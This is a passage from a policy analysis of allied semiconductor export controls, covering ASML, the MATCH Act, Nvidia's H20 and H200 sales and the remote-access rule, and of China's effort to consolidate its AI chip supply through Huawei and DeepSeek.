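The number of announced controls is a poor measure of how much an ally gave up. After its EUV decision, the Netherlands announced new controls in March 2023, September 2024, October 2024 and January 2025, but China's share of ASML's immersion machines rose from 26% to 70% between 2022 and 2024.

Without the controls, ASML would probably also have sold China EUV machines and more of its best immersion models. But the company lost less than the value of those machines, because Chinese buyers nearly tripled their orders for the older NXT:1980i in 2024 and factories elsewhere bought some of the advanced machines that China could not. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2022 that excluding China from all growth would not change the company's outlook for 2030 very much, because the chip factories would be built elsewhere. If he was right, the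 Dutch government could restrict ASML's best machines without greatly reducing the company's sales.

Not every aligned rule reflects willing cooperation. By January 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had an exemption to protect, so their updates that month are weaker evidence of willingness than the January 2023 agreement. TSMC's break with Huawei is weaker evidence still. *Fortune*, however, understated Dutch willingness when it wrote that American rules had stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China, because blocking those sales was the clearest Dutch choice of the period.

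### Verdict for 2018 to January 2025

The evidence moderately supports the prediction that allies sacrifice more as rivalry grows. The Dutch gave up EUV sales to China within about a year of the first tariff increases. After 2022, the Netherlands and Japan restricted more of their own exports when the United States did, instead of leaving the burden to Washington. But these sacrifices were small compared with the business that continued, and South Korea made almost none. Whether the timing fits the prediction also depends on how one measures rivalry. The 2023 rules came as the conflict over technology was growing, but tariffs had been level for three years.

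The evidence that allies sacrificed willingly is weaker. The EUV decision is the best example, since American law did not apply to the machine, but it followed months of lobbying. None of the major Dutch or Japanese controls clearly came before an American request, and by December 2024 Washington was relying more on threats to act without its allies' consent.

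## Allied controls in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three days after Japan proposed its latest controls on chipmaking tools. The Commerce Department had updated its chip controls about once a year since October 2022 but made no substantive change for more than a year after December 2024, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Meanwhile, Washington let Nvidia sell better chips to China and imposed tariffs on its allies' goods. By April 2026, members of Congress wanted to force the same allies to stop selling chipmaking tools to China.

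### The end of the diffusion rule

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. Chip companies and partner governments had protested the rule, as Morrison Foerster notes. The bureau promised a replacement but did not settle what it would contain. For the next 18 months exporters did not know how much of the old rule still applied, because parts of it had restated earlier guidance.

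The decision let Nvidia sell more freely to the middle group of countries. It imposed no new burden on the allies, but it removed a privilege that came with being an ally. Until November 2026, companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence, just as Japanese companies could, although the Singaporean and Malaysian governments had given up far less than Japan's.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200

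Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, keeping its computing power below the American export limits. On 15 April 2025, at the height of the tariff fight, the company disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there and expected to record charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration decided to allow the sales, a reversal that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to a deal on rare earths. In August Trump said Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

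On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still approves H200 sales case by case. Chinese reluctance to buy kept sales below what American policy allowed.

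The timing fits the prediction that sacrifice rises and falls with rivalry. Washington gave up H20 sales when tariffs peaked, resumed them after tariffs fell, and approved H200 sales during the truce. The timing could also reflect ordinary bargaining, since the administration wanted rare earths and had chips to offer.

### Tariffs on allies and licences for Korean plants

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 20% on goods from the European Union, 24% on Japan, 25% on South Korea and 32% on Taiwan. Deals that summer set the rate at 15% on most goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea. The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 removed the legal basis for these tariffs too, but CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, written that spring, still describes steep tariffs on European countries. In December 2026 European governments were preparing for another round of tariffs, according to the Taiwanese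 news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

When players in a public goods game can punish one another, they mostly fine people who contributed little. Trump's tariffs, by contrast, hit allies regardless of what they had done to control chip exports. The Dutch could not earn a lower rate by restricting ASML's exports, because the European deal covered the whole EU. The tariffs were useless as punishment for free riding, and they made it harder for allied governments to justify granting American requests at home.

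Washington put more direct pressure on South Korean companies. In 2023 it had replaced the one-year authorisations for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China with open-ended permission to import American tools. In August 2025 the Commerce Department called this permission a loophole and revoked it, effective 31 December. It said it would license the tools needed to run the existing plants, but not tools to expand or upgrade them. Both companies then received licences for 2026, which CSIS describes as temporary one-year waivers that let them import foreign DUV machines.

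Annual renewal gives Washington leverage over Seoul because it can refuse the licences each year. It also makes planning harder for the Korean companies, which must order machines for their plants long in advance. So far, the main effect on the companies has been uncertainty, and they have kept producing in China.

### The Nexperia dispute

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and other products. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended the list to companies in which a listed firm held at least half the shares, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company under a 1952 emergency law. It said it feared Nexperia's managers would move technology and production out of Europe.

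China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company packages most of its chips. Car factories ran short of chips, and Honda had to shut down facilities in Mexico. In November the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year as part of the truce with China, and the Dutch suspended their order soon afterwards.

CSIS concludes that American pressure contributed to the Dutch decision. If so, an ally acted partly because of an American rule, faced Chinese retaliation, and then saw Washington trade the rule away within six weeks. This resembles the abandonment that Snyder said allies fear. The case is only indirect evidence about AI, because Nexperia's chips are useless for training models and the Dutch also wanted to protect European supplies.

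### The Pax Silica declaration

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on supply chains for AI. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia signed it at the launch, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands took part in the launch meeting without signing, and Taiwan attended as a guest.

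The declaration's signatories promise to cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and data centres, to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, and to protect sensitive technology. The declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't list goods that members must stop selling or set penalties for members that do nothing. A government could sign it without changing which chipmaking tools it licenses.

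Pax Silica's members are not the same countries that matter for export controls. The Netherlands, which makes the machines China most needs, did not sign at the launch, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which mainly buy chips, joined within weeks. Signing alone does not count as a contribution, but Pax Silica may lead to joint projects that require members to give something up, and those would count.

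### What the MATCH Act would require

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill to bring allied controls up to the American standard. The bill has two main restrictions.

It would keep tools out of China, whoever the buyer was, if China and other "countries of concern" can't make them at a comparable quality and in large enough volumes to meet 75% of their own demand. The list must include every immersion DUV machine, as well as tools for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and the vertical connections between stacked chips, which high-bandwidth memory needs.

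The bill would also cut off nearly all American and allied equipment, parts and repairs to any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips. The same would apply to every facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the Chinese toolmakers, including their affiliates and joint ventures. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

The procedure has four steps:

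1. Within 60 days of the Act becoming law, the Commerce and State departments list the tools and factories.
2. They ask each allied supplier country to adopt the same controls, and tell Congress what incentives they could offer.
3. Within 150 days, Commerce applies the controls to American tools. The departments certify either that an ally has matched them or that diplomacy has failed.
4. If it has failed, Commerce extends American controls to that ally's tools, refuses licences for servicing at the listed factories, and bans sales to them.

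The departments can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps to comply. Commerce can lift the controls once the ally has matched them, and must restore them if the ally later weakens its own.

The Act would reach much further than the rules did during the dispute over the EUV machine, when the threshold for American components was 25%. It would cover products with any American content, as well as products that contain chips made with American technology. According to ChinaTalk, a company that defied the controls could lose access to American technology, be fined or have assets seized.

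Representative Michael Baumgartner, who sponsored the House bill, offered a softer version in June as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
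| Licence applications | Policy of refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

After agreeing to controls in January 2023, Japan took about six months to bring them into force and the Netherlands about seven. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. CSIS adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. Both allies restricted goods on their own outside the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023, so CSIS overstates the obstacle when it argues that neither can.

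### Why the sponsors want it

*Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) describes two gaps in the present rules. Chinese companies can use front companies and subsidiaries to avoid controls on named buyers, and allied firms can provide them with tools and repairs that American firms are not allowed to provide. Senator Pete Ricketts complained that this "status quo puts American companies last".

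Repairs are probably the more important gap. Dutch and Japanese companies may still service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect these machines to become unusable within a year without support. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, estimates that the share of working chips would decline within 12 to 18 months. CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales alone would come too late to do much.

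A ban on servicing might accomplish less than its supporters expect. ChinaTalk notes that most of the engineers who maintain these machines in China are Chinese and could go to work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers that produce light for DUV machines, although at least one Chinese company makes alternatives. China already has etching and deposition tools good enough for advanced chips. The Act could do the most damage in lithography, where Chinese industry meets only about 1% of the country's needs, according to CSIS. The Netherlands would bear most of the financial cost of those restrictions.

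### What compliance would cost ASML

JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. The table applies these percentages to ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion and compares the results with the loss of all Chinese sales.

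| Loss | Share of revenue | Amount at 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's estimate for 2028 | 10% | €3.3 billion |
| Dassen's estimate for a full servicing ban | 14–15% | €4.6–4.9 billion |
| All sales to China, at the 2026 share | About 20% | €6.5 billion |
| All sales to China, at the 2025 share | 27–33% | €8.8–10.8 billion |

The last row gives a range because CSIS reports 27% and IO+ reports 33%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion is at risk, which is close to all of ASML's Chinese business.

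If China still accounted for a fifth of ASML's sales in 2028, JPMorgan's estimate would mean that ASML loses half of its Chinese business. The rest could continue because the Act exempts existing foreign-owned plants and does not ban every older machine. ASML could also sell some of the blocked machines elsewhere, as it did after 2023. Dassen's estimate would mean losing about three quarters of the Chinese business. He has a reason to choose a high number, but a servicing ban could also reduce sales of new machines, because a customer who can't get a machine repaired is unlikely to buy another.

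Either way, this would be a larger sacrifice than the controls of 2023. The Act would also ban the older NXT:1980i, which Chinese customers bought instead after 2023. But ASML's dependence on China has fallen by nearly half since 2024, when Chinese buyers supplied 36% of its revenue. The Dutch are objecting loudly despite this drop, which suggests that money is not their only concern.

These estimates leave out Chinese retaliation, which the Dutch have good reason to expect after Nexperia. ASML could also break Chinese law by obeying the Act, because China's blocking rules penalise companies that comply with some foreign sanctions. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML, and CSIS warns that cutting them off during a global memory shortage would raise prices for data centres everywhere, including in the United States.

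### Objections from Europe and the bill's progress

The Dutch government opposed the bill because it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may export, and it prefers to judge licences case by case. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma raised the matter in Washington and promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill. Members of the Dutch parliament backed them, and some called for European measures to protect ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news summary. ASML has repeatedly called the bill a bad idea.

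The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than impose them on one another. Member states' trade ministers have also complained. The White House reportedly told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's own initiative. That may be true, since CSIS considers the bill at odds with the administration's policy, but it leaves European governments with no one to negotiate with.

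Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same rules as ASML. Japan's position is probably more awkward than the Netherlands', because its companies compete with American firms in etching and deposition tools, and the Act is meant to end their advantage over those firms. CSIS doubts that Japanese politics would favour legally binding alignment after Trump's recent remarks about Japan.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, by 36 votes to 8 according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that the House passed its version of the defence bill in July while the Senate's was stalled.

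On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills to the final package. The most important was the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act's prospects were less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to lobby against the MATCH Act in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

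### The rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and training a model there over the internet. The export controls on chips did not clearly prevent this. The gap drew more attention in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

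The rule that followed took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Developers of leading models use many thousands, but a smaller company could do useful work with fewer than 760.

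Morrison Foerster explains that the rule closes some obvious loopholes. Data centres that pool their work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large Chinese customer's work across several buildings. The rule also applies when an operator buys chips for another purpose and later rents them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

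The rule's new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil don't apply to buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

The exception can be defended on security grounds, because Washington can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets. The core allies are not among the five, but their companies are affected. For example, a Japanese cloud company building in Singapore needs a licence that an American one does not.

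The rule shows how divided the American government was. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and ordered its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

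### Contributions, coercion and defection

In this section, an act is a contribution if a member gives something up for the bloc's shared aim, coercion if one member forces a loss on another, and defection if a member gains by helping the rival bloc. Several acts fit more than one category.

| Act | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | American contribution | Nvidia lost sales that it would otherwise have made |
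| H20 and H200 approvals | American defection | Nvidia and the US government earn money from China's purchases |
| Tariffs on allies | Coercion | The aim was trade concessions, so they are weak evidence about chips |
| Annual licences for Korean plants | Coercion | Washington can now threaten the plants every year |
| Dutch action at Nexperia | Partly a contribution | The Dutch took losses, but also had European aims |
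| MATCH Act, if Congress passes it | Coercion of allies and an American contribution | It would also restrict American toolmakers |
| Dutch opposition to the Act | Not defection so far | The existing Dutch controls remain |
| Remote access rule | American contribution and coercion of outsiders | American chip sellers and cloud companies lose Chinese business, while foreign ones also lose ground to American rivals |

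Classifying the H200 approvals as defection is the most debatable of these judgements. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips stay dependent on American technology. If the administration sincerely believes this, it deserves the same benefit of the doubt as the Dutch, who expect the MATCH Act to speed up the progress of China's toolmakers.

However, the payment counts against Washington, because taking a quarter of the revenue gave it a reason to approve sales whether or not they made China more dependent. Washington was in the position of the player in the worked example who sells a token to the rival group.

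A better defence of selling chips to China while asking allies to withhold chipmaking tools is that a chip provides computing power for a few years, whereas a lithography machine can make chips for much longer and China can't build a good one. A bloc might reasonably sell chips and withhold the machines. But this doesn't answer the allies' main complaint about who loses business, since Nvidia keeps a market under this policy and ASML loses one. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, argue that such selective enforcement could erode European trust. The experiments give them some support, since many people contribute only when they expect others to do the same.

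### The case for pressure

American supporters of the Act reply that the allies have had years to act voluntarily. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, in October 2022, and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. ChinaTalk reports that Congress now considers this grace period over. Rep. Michael McCaul, in remarks published by his office, called for an "ironclad signed agreement" in place of trust. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, wants to hold the allies' "feet to the fire". On this view, more American pressure should produce more alignment, because every earlier step towards alignment followed such pressure.

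The record supports the first half of that argument better than the second. Allies did adopt controls after American requests, and they acted fastest once exemption required alignment. But the two decisions that mattered most for lithography did not clearly depend on such a threat. The Dutch let the EUV licence expire after lobbying, and the January 2023 agreement came after the United States had accepted losses itself.

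"Unilateral pressure" can therefore mean giving up one's own sales, as Washington did in 2022, or controlling other countries' sales, as the MATCH Act would have it do. Success with the first method is not good evidence that the second would work, particularly while Washington is selling H200s.

ChinaTalk discusses an earlier case in which coercion failed. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to cause such a revolt, because allies have had years of warning, already tolerate some use of American rules abroad, and stand to lose sales but not energy security. These differences are real, and ASML also could not easily defy an American order as the pipeline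 companies did, because it needs American components to build its machines.

The threat may therefore work even if the allies resent it. A Dutch government facing American control of ASML's exports might adopt its own controls to keep some say over licences, much as it did with the older immersion machines in September 2024.

### The predictions after the peak in rivalry

Tariffs between the United States and China peaked in April 2025, and the test allows governments a year to respond. Dutch controls on measuring equipment took effect that month, but the Netherlands had announced them in January, when Japan also announced additions to its own controls. Neither country seems to have followed with a comparable public restriction on chipmaking tools by April 2026. South Korea's loss of its open-ended permissions doesn't count as a sacrifice, because Washington made that decision. The fall in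 China's share of ASML's sales doesn't count either, because it followed an unusual surge as ASML filled old orders.

On this evidence, the prediction that allies sacrifice more as rivalry rises failed in its clearest case. Secret licence refusals could change that result, and CSIS says that both governments often restrict their toolmakers discreetly. The American tariffs also complicate the result because they reached the allies in the same month.

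The prediction that members sacrifice willingly did worse. The United States first asked its allies for controls, then offered exemptions, then drafted a law with a deadline, while the Dutch went from quiet compliance to open opposition. If Congress enacts the Senate text on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline will fall on 30 May 2027. Controls that the Dutch or Japanese adopt shortly before then will be weak evidence of willingness. It would be better evidence if an ally restricted something the bill does not cover, or adopted controls after Congress had dropped the bill.

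## Consolidation of national AI efforts in China and the United States

If competition between groups increases cooperation within them, Chinese companies, ministries and provinces should pool more of their effort as competition with the United States grows. Chinese companies that disagree with Beijing seldom say so in public, but their preferences show in which chips they try to buy, where they rent computers and whose engineers they hire.

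Chinese AI developers have reason both to pool their efforts on chips and to free ride. A new chip needs customers who find its faults and write software for it, and each customer's work makes the chip more useful to the next. Every developer would gain from a good domestic alternative to Nvidia, but each would rather let someone else struggle with the early versions. A developer that buys Huawei's Ascend chips when it could have had Nvidia's therefore contributes to a public good for the Chinese bloc.

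### How Beijing directs the effort

In March 2023 the Chinese Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which sets research priorities for the ministries and oversees what officials call the "new whole-nation system". Under the old system, which produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellites, the leadership chose a goal and divided the work among institutes and factories across the country. The new system also includes private companies and investment funds.

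Reuters reported in December 2025 that Huawei was coordinating companies and state research institutes in a secret project to build a Chinese EUV machine. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, which the government wanted by 2028.

The main funds and plans have these dates and sizes:

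| Instrument | Date | Size or aim |
|---|---|---|
| First state chip fund | 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| Second state chip fund | 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| Third state chip fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan |
| AI Plus plan | August 2025 | AI devices and agents in over 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| Five-year plan | 2026–2030 | "Extraordinary measures" for chips and other core technologies |

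The third chip fund is slightly larger than the first two combined. Its money came from the finance ministry, local state investors and the largest state-owned banks. It also invests in the AI fund, so adding the two funds' amounts would count some money twice. The chip funds grew as the rivalry did, which fits the claim, but Beijing set up the first one four years before the tariffs, so it evidently wanted its own chip industry anyway.

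The AI Plus plan is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. It does little to make competing developers work together.

Beijing also tells companies what to buy, usually in private instructions that are reported later. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to the *Financial Times*. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. By December chip factories that wanted to expand had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers.

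Some local governments have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips, which need more power for the same work. A company that recovers its extra costs this way has not made a sacrifice.

Companies have also formed alliances. In July 2025 the model developer StepFun and several chipmakers, including Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads, announced a Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance. Membership, like signing the Pax Silica declaration, is little evidence of commitment until a member gives something up for the alliance.

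### What Huawei and DeepSeek do for each other

Much of the difficulty in switching chips comes from software. Developers have written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and the most demanding parts must be rewritten before a model runs well on an Ascend chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. It predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

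DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, has done much of this rewriting. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. On 1 December it announced the release of DeepInfer, the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers. Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for that model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first piece of an answer was 277 milliseconds. This slightly overstates the chips' speed, because DeepSeek had already stored its processing of most of the input.

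When the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, DeepSeek still served its users mostly on Western hardware, and using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chips can run finished models but still struggle with the harder job of training them, although Huawei chips have now helped to refine a DeepSeek model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there and use them only for running models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is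 plausible.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the companies' relationship as a trade. Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove that its chips work, and DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs. If DeepSeek can't get enough Nvidia chips, using Huawei's is little sacrifice. DeepSeek did lose time when its training run was delayed, but even that sacrifice was not wholly voluntary, since the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips.

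DeepSeek also released the code publicly, so both American developers and other Chinese developers can build on it, and it supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips too. The code for Huawei's Ascend chips is mainly useful in China, since Huawei sells few of them abroad, but DeepSeek did not withhold it from outsiders. The company has also helped Nvidia directly. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) repeats a story from the investor and AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, who says that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, once visited DeepSeek's engineers and received suggestions for chip design. The visit was probably around 2024, when the rivalry over chips was already intense.

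### Why so few H200s reach China

After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, few of the chips reached mainland China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account implies that Chinese companies were choosing not to buy the H200.

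Chinese AI developers, however, have asked for more Nvidia H200 chips than Beijing may let them buy. In July 2026 Beijing told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000 (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) puts the companies' requests at more than twice that, above 400,000.

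American licences reportedly let ByteDance and Tencent buy up to 100,000 H200 chips each, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The two companies reportedly received only 10,000 each in August (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*).

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A mainland quote for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year (EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026)), which also suggests a shortage, though nobody has confirmed a sale at that price. So the orders look weak mainly because the Chinese government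 would not let companies take the chips.

This is a large sacrifice for the bloc, and the companies did not choose it. It may also help Huawei less than it appears to. Huawei shelved the overseas launch of its AI chips in September because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so it won't sell more this year because Nvidia's chips are stuck in Hong Kong. It does gain a promise of future customers, and more developers who have to learn its software now.

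Analysts quoted in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing allowed some purchases in July to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training, while keeping self-sufficiency as the goal. If they are right, officials know the policy's drawbacks and adjust it when those become too serious.

### How much computing power China has built

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. According to Epoch AI's full report on Huawei's plans, Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and should make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Its projected 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, compared with 880,000 for Huawei.

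Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million "domestic" chips, or a third, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The shortage also limits how many chips DeepSeek can buy. Huawei may need more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order for 160,000 chips, according to Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*.

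The best evidence on a single Chinese site comes from Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, then estimated how much power its computers could use and how many chips that power would run. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

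The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is correct, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity. Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The table converts these quantities to H100 equivalents. An H200 counts as one H100, since the two have the same processing speed, and an Ascend 950DT counts as half. The figure for rented chips comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

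| Computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's planned Ascend cluster | About 80,000 |
| Horinger, chips in operation | About 81,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | About 880,000 |
| Foreign computing power that China rents | About 1 million |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | About 23 million |

The chips in Hong Kong would amount to more than seven times those at Horinger, or about two thirds of Huawei's chip output this year, which gives some idea of how much Beijing is asking its developers to do without.

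The size of the Horinger site is weak evidence of how united China is, because export controls would keep Chinese data centres small even if every company cooperated perfectly. The distribution of Huawei's chips is better evidence. By August, Horinger had taken about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips sold. A country that put everything into one national effort would probably concentrate its scarce chips more than that.

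### Price wars, idle data centres and rented chips

Chinese developers compete hard with one another. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, ByteDance priced its own at 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens, which it said was 99% below the industry norm. Within a week Alibaba had cut one price by 97% and Baidu had made two models free. Before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu promised a total of about 4.5 billion yuan in giveaways and promotions to win users for their chatbots. The companies competed for customers both in 2024, when technology controls were tightening, and before the 2026 holiday, when tariffs were well below their peak.

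Chinese local governments duplicate one another's work. At a meeting on cities in July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In March that year, *MIT Technology Review* had reported that Chinese companies and local governments announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and that up to 80% of new capacity was unused, according to Chinese outlets. Capacity can sit unused even though Huawei can't meet demand, because many of the centres were too small, too remote or too poorly equipped for the work developers wanted to do. Scattering chips across these centres wasted them when they were the resource China was shortest of.

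Chinese companies seek foreign chips abroad as well as in Hong Kong. They rent foreign computing power equal to about 1 million H100s, more than Huawei will produce in 2026. ServerNews reported a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it did so in October, before the American rule on remote access took effect. A developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia finishes its work sooner and leaves others to find the bugs in Ascend software. This is free riding in the sense used here, though the developer could argue that China also needs good models.

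Staff move between competing Chinese AI companies, which sometimes leads to disputes. Zhou Chang, who had helped lead Alibaba's Qwen models, left for ByteDance in 2024, and Alibaba took him to arbitration over a non-compete agreement. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, later joined Xiaomi. Companies have also faced accusations of copying models. In 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of basing one of its Pangu models on Qwen, which Huawei denied.

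### Pooling by choice and by command

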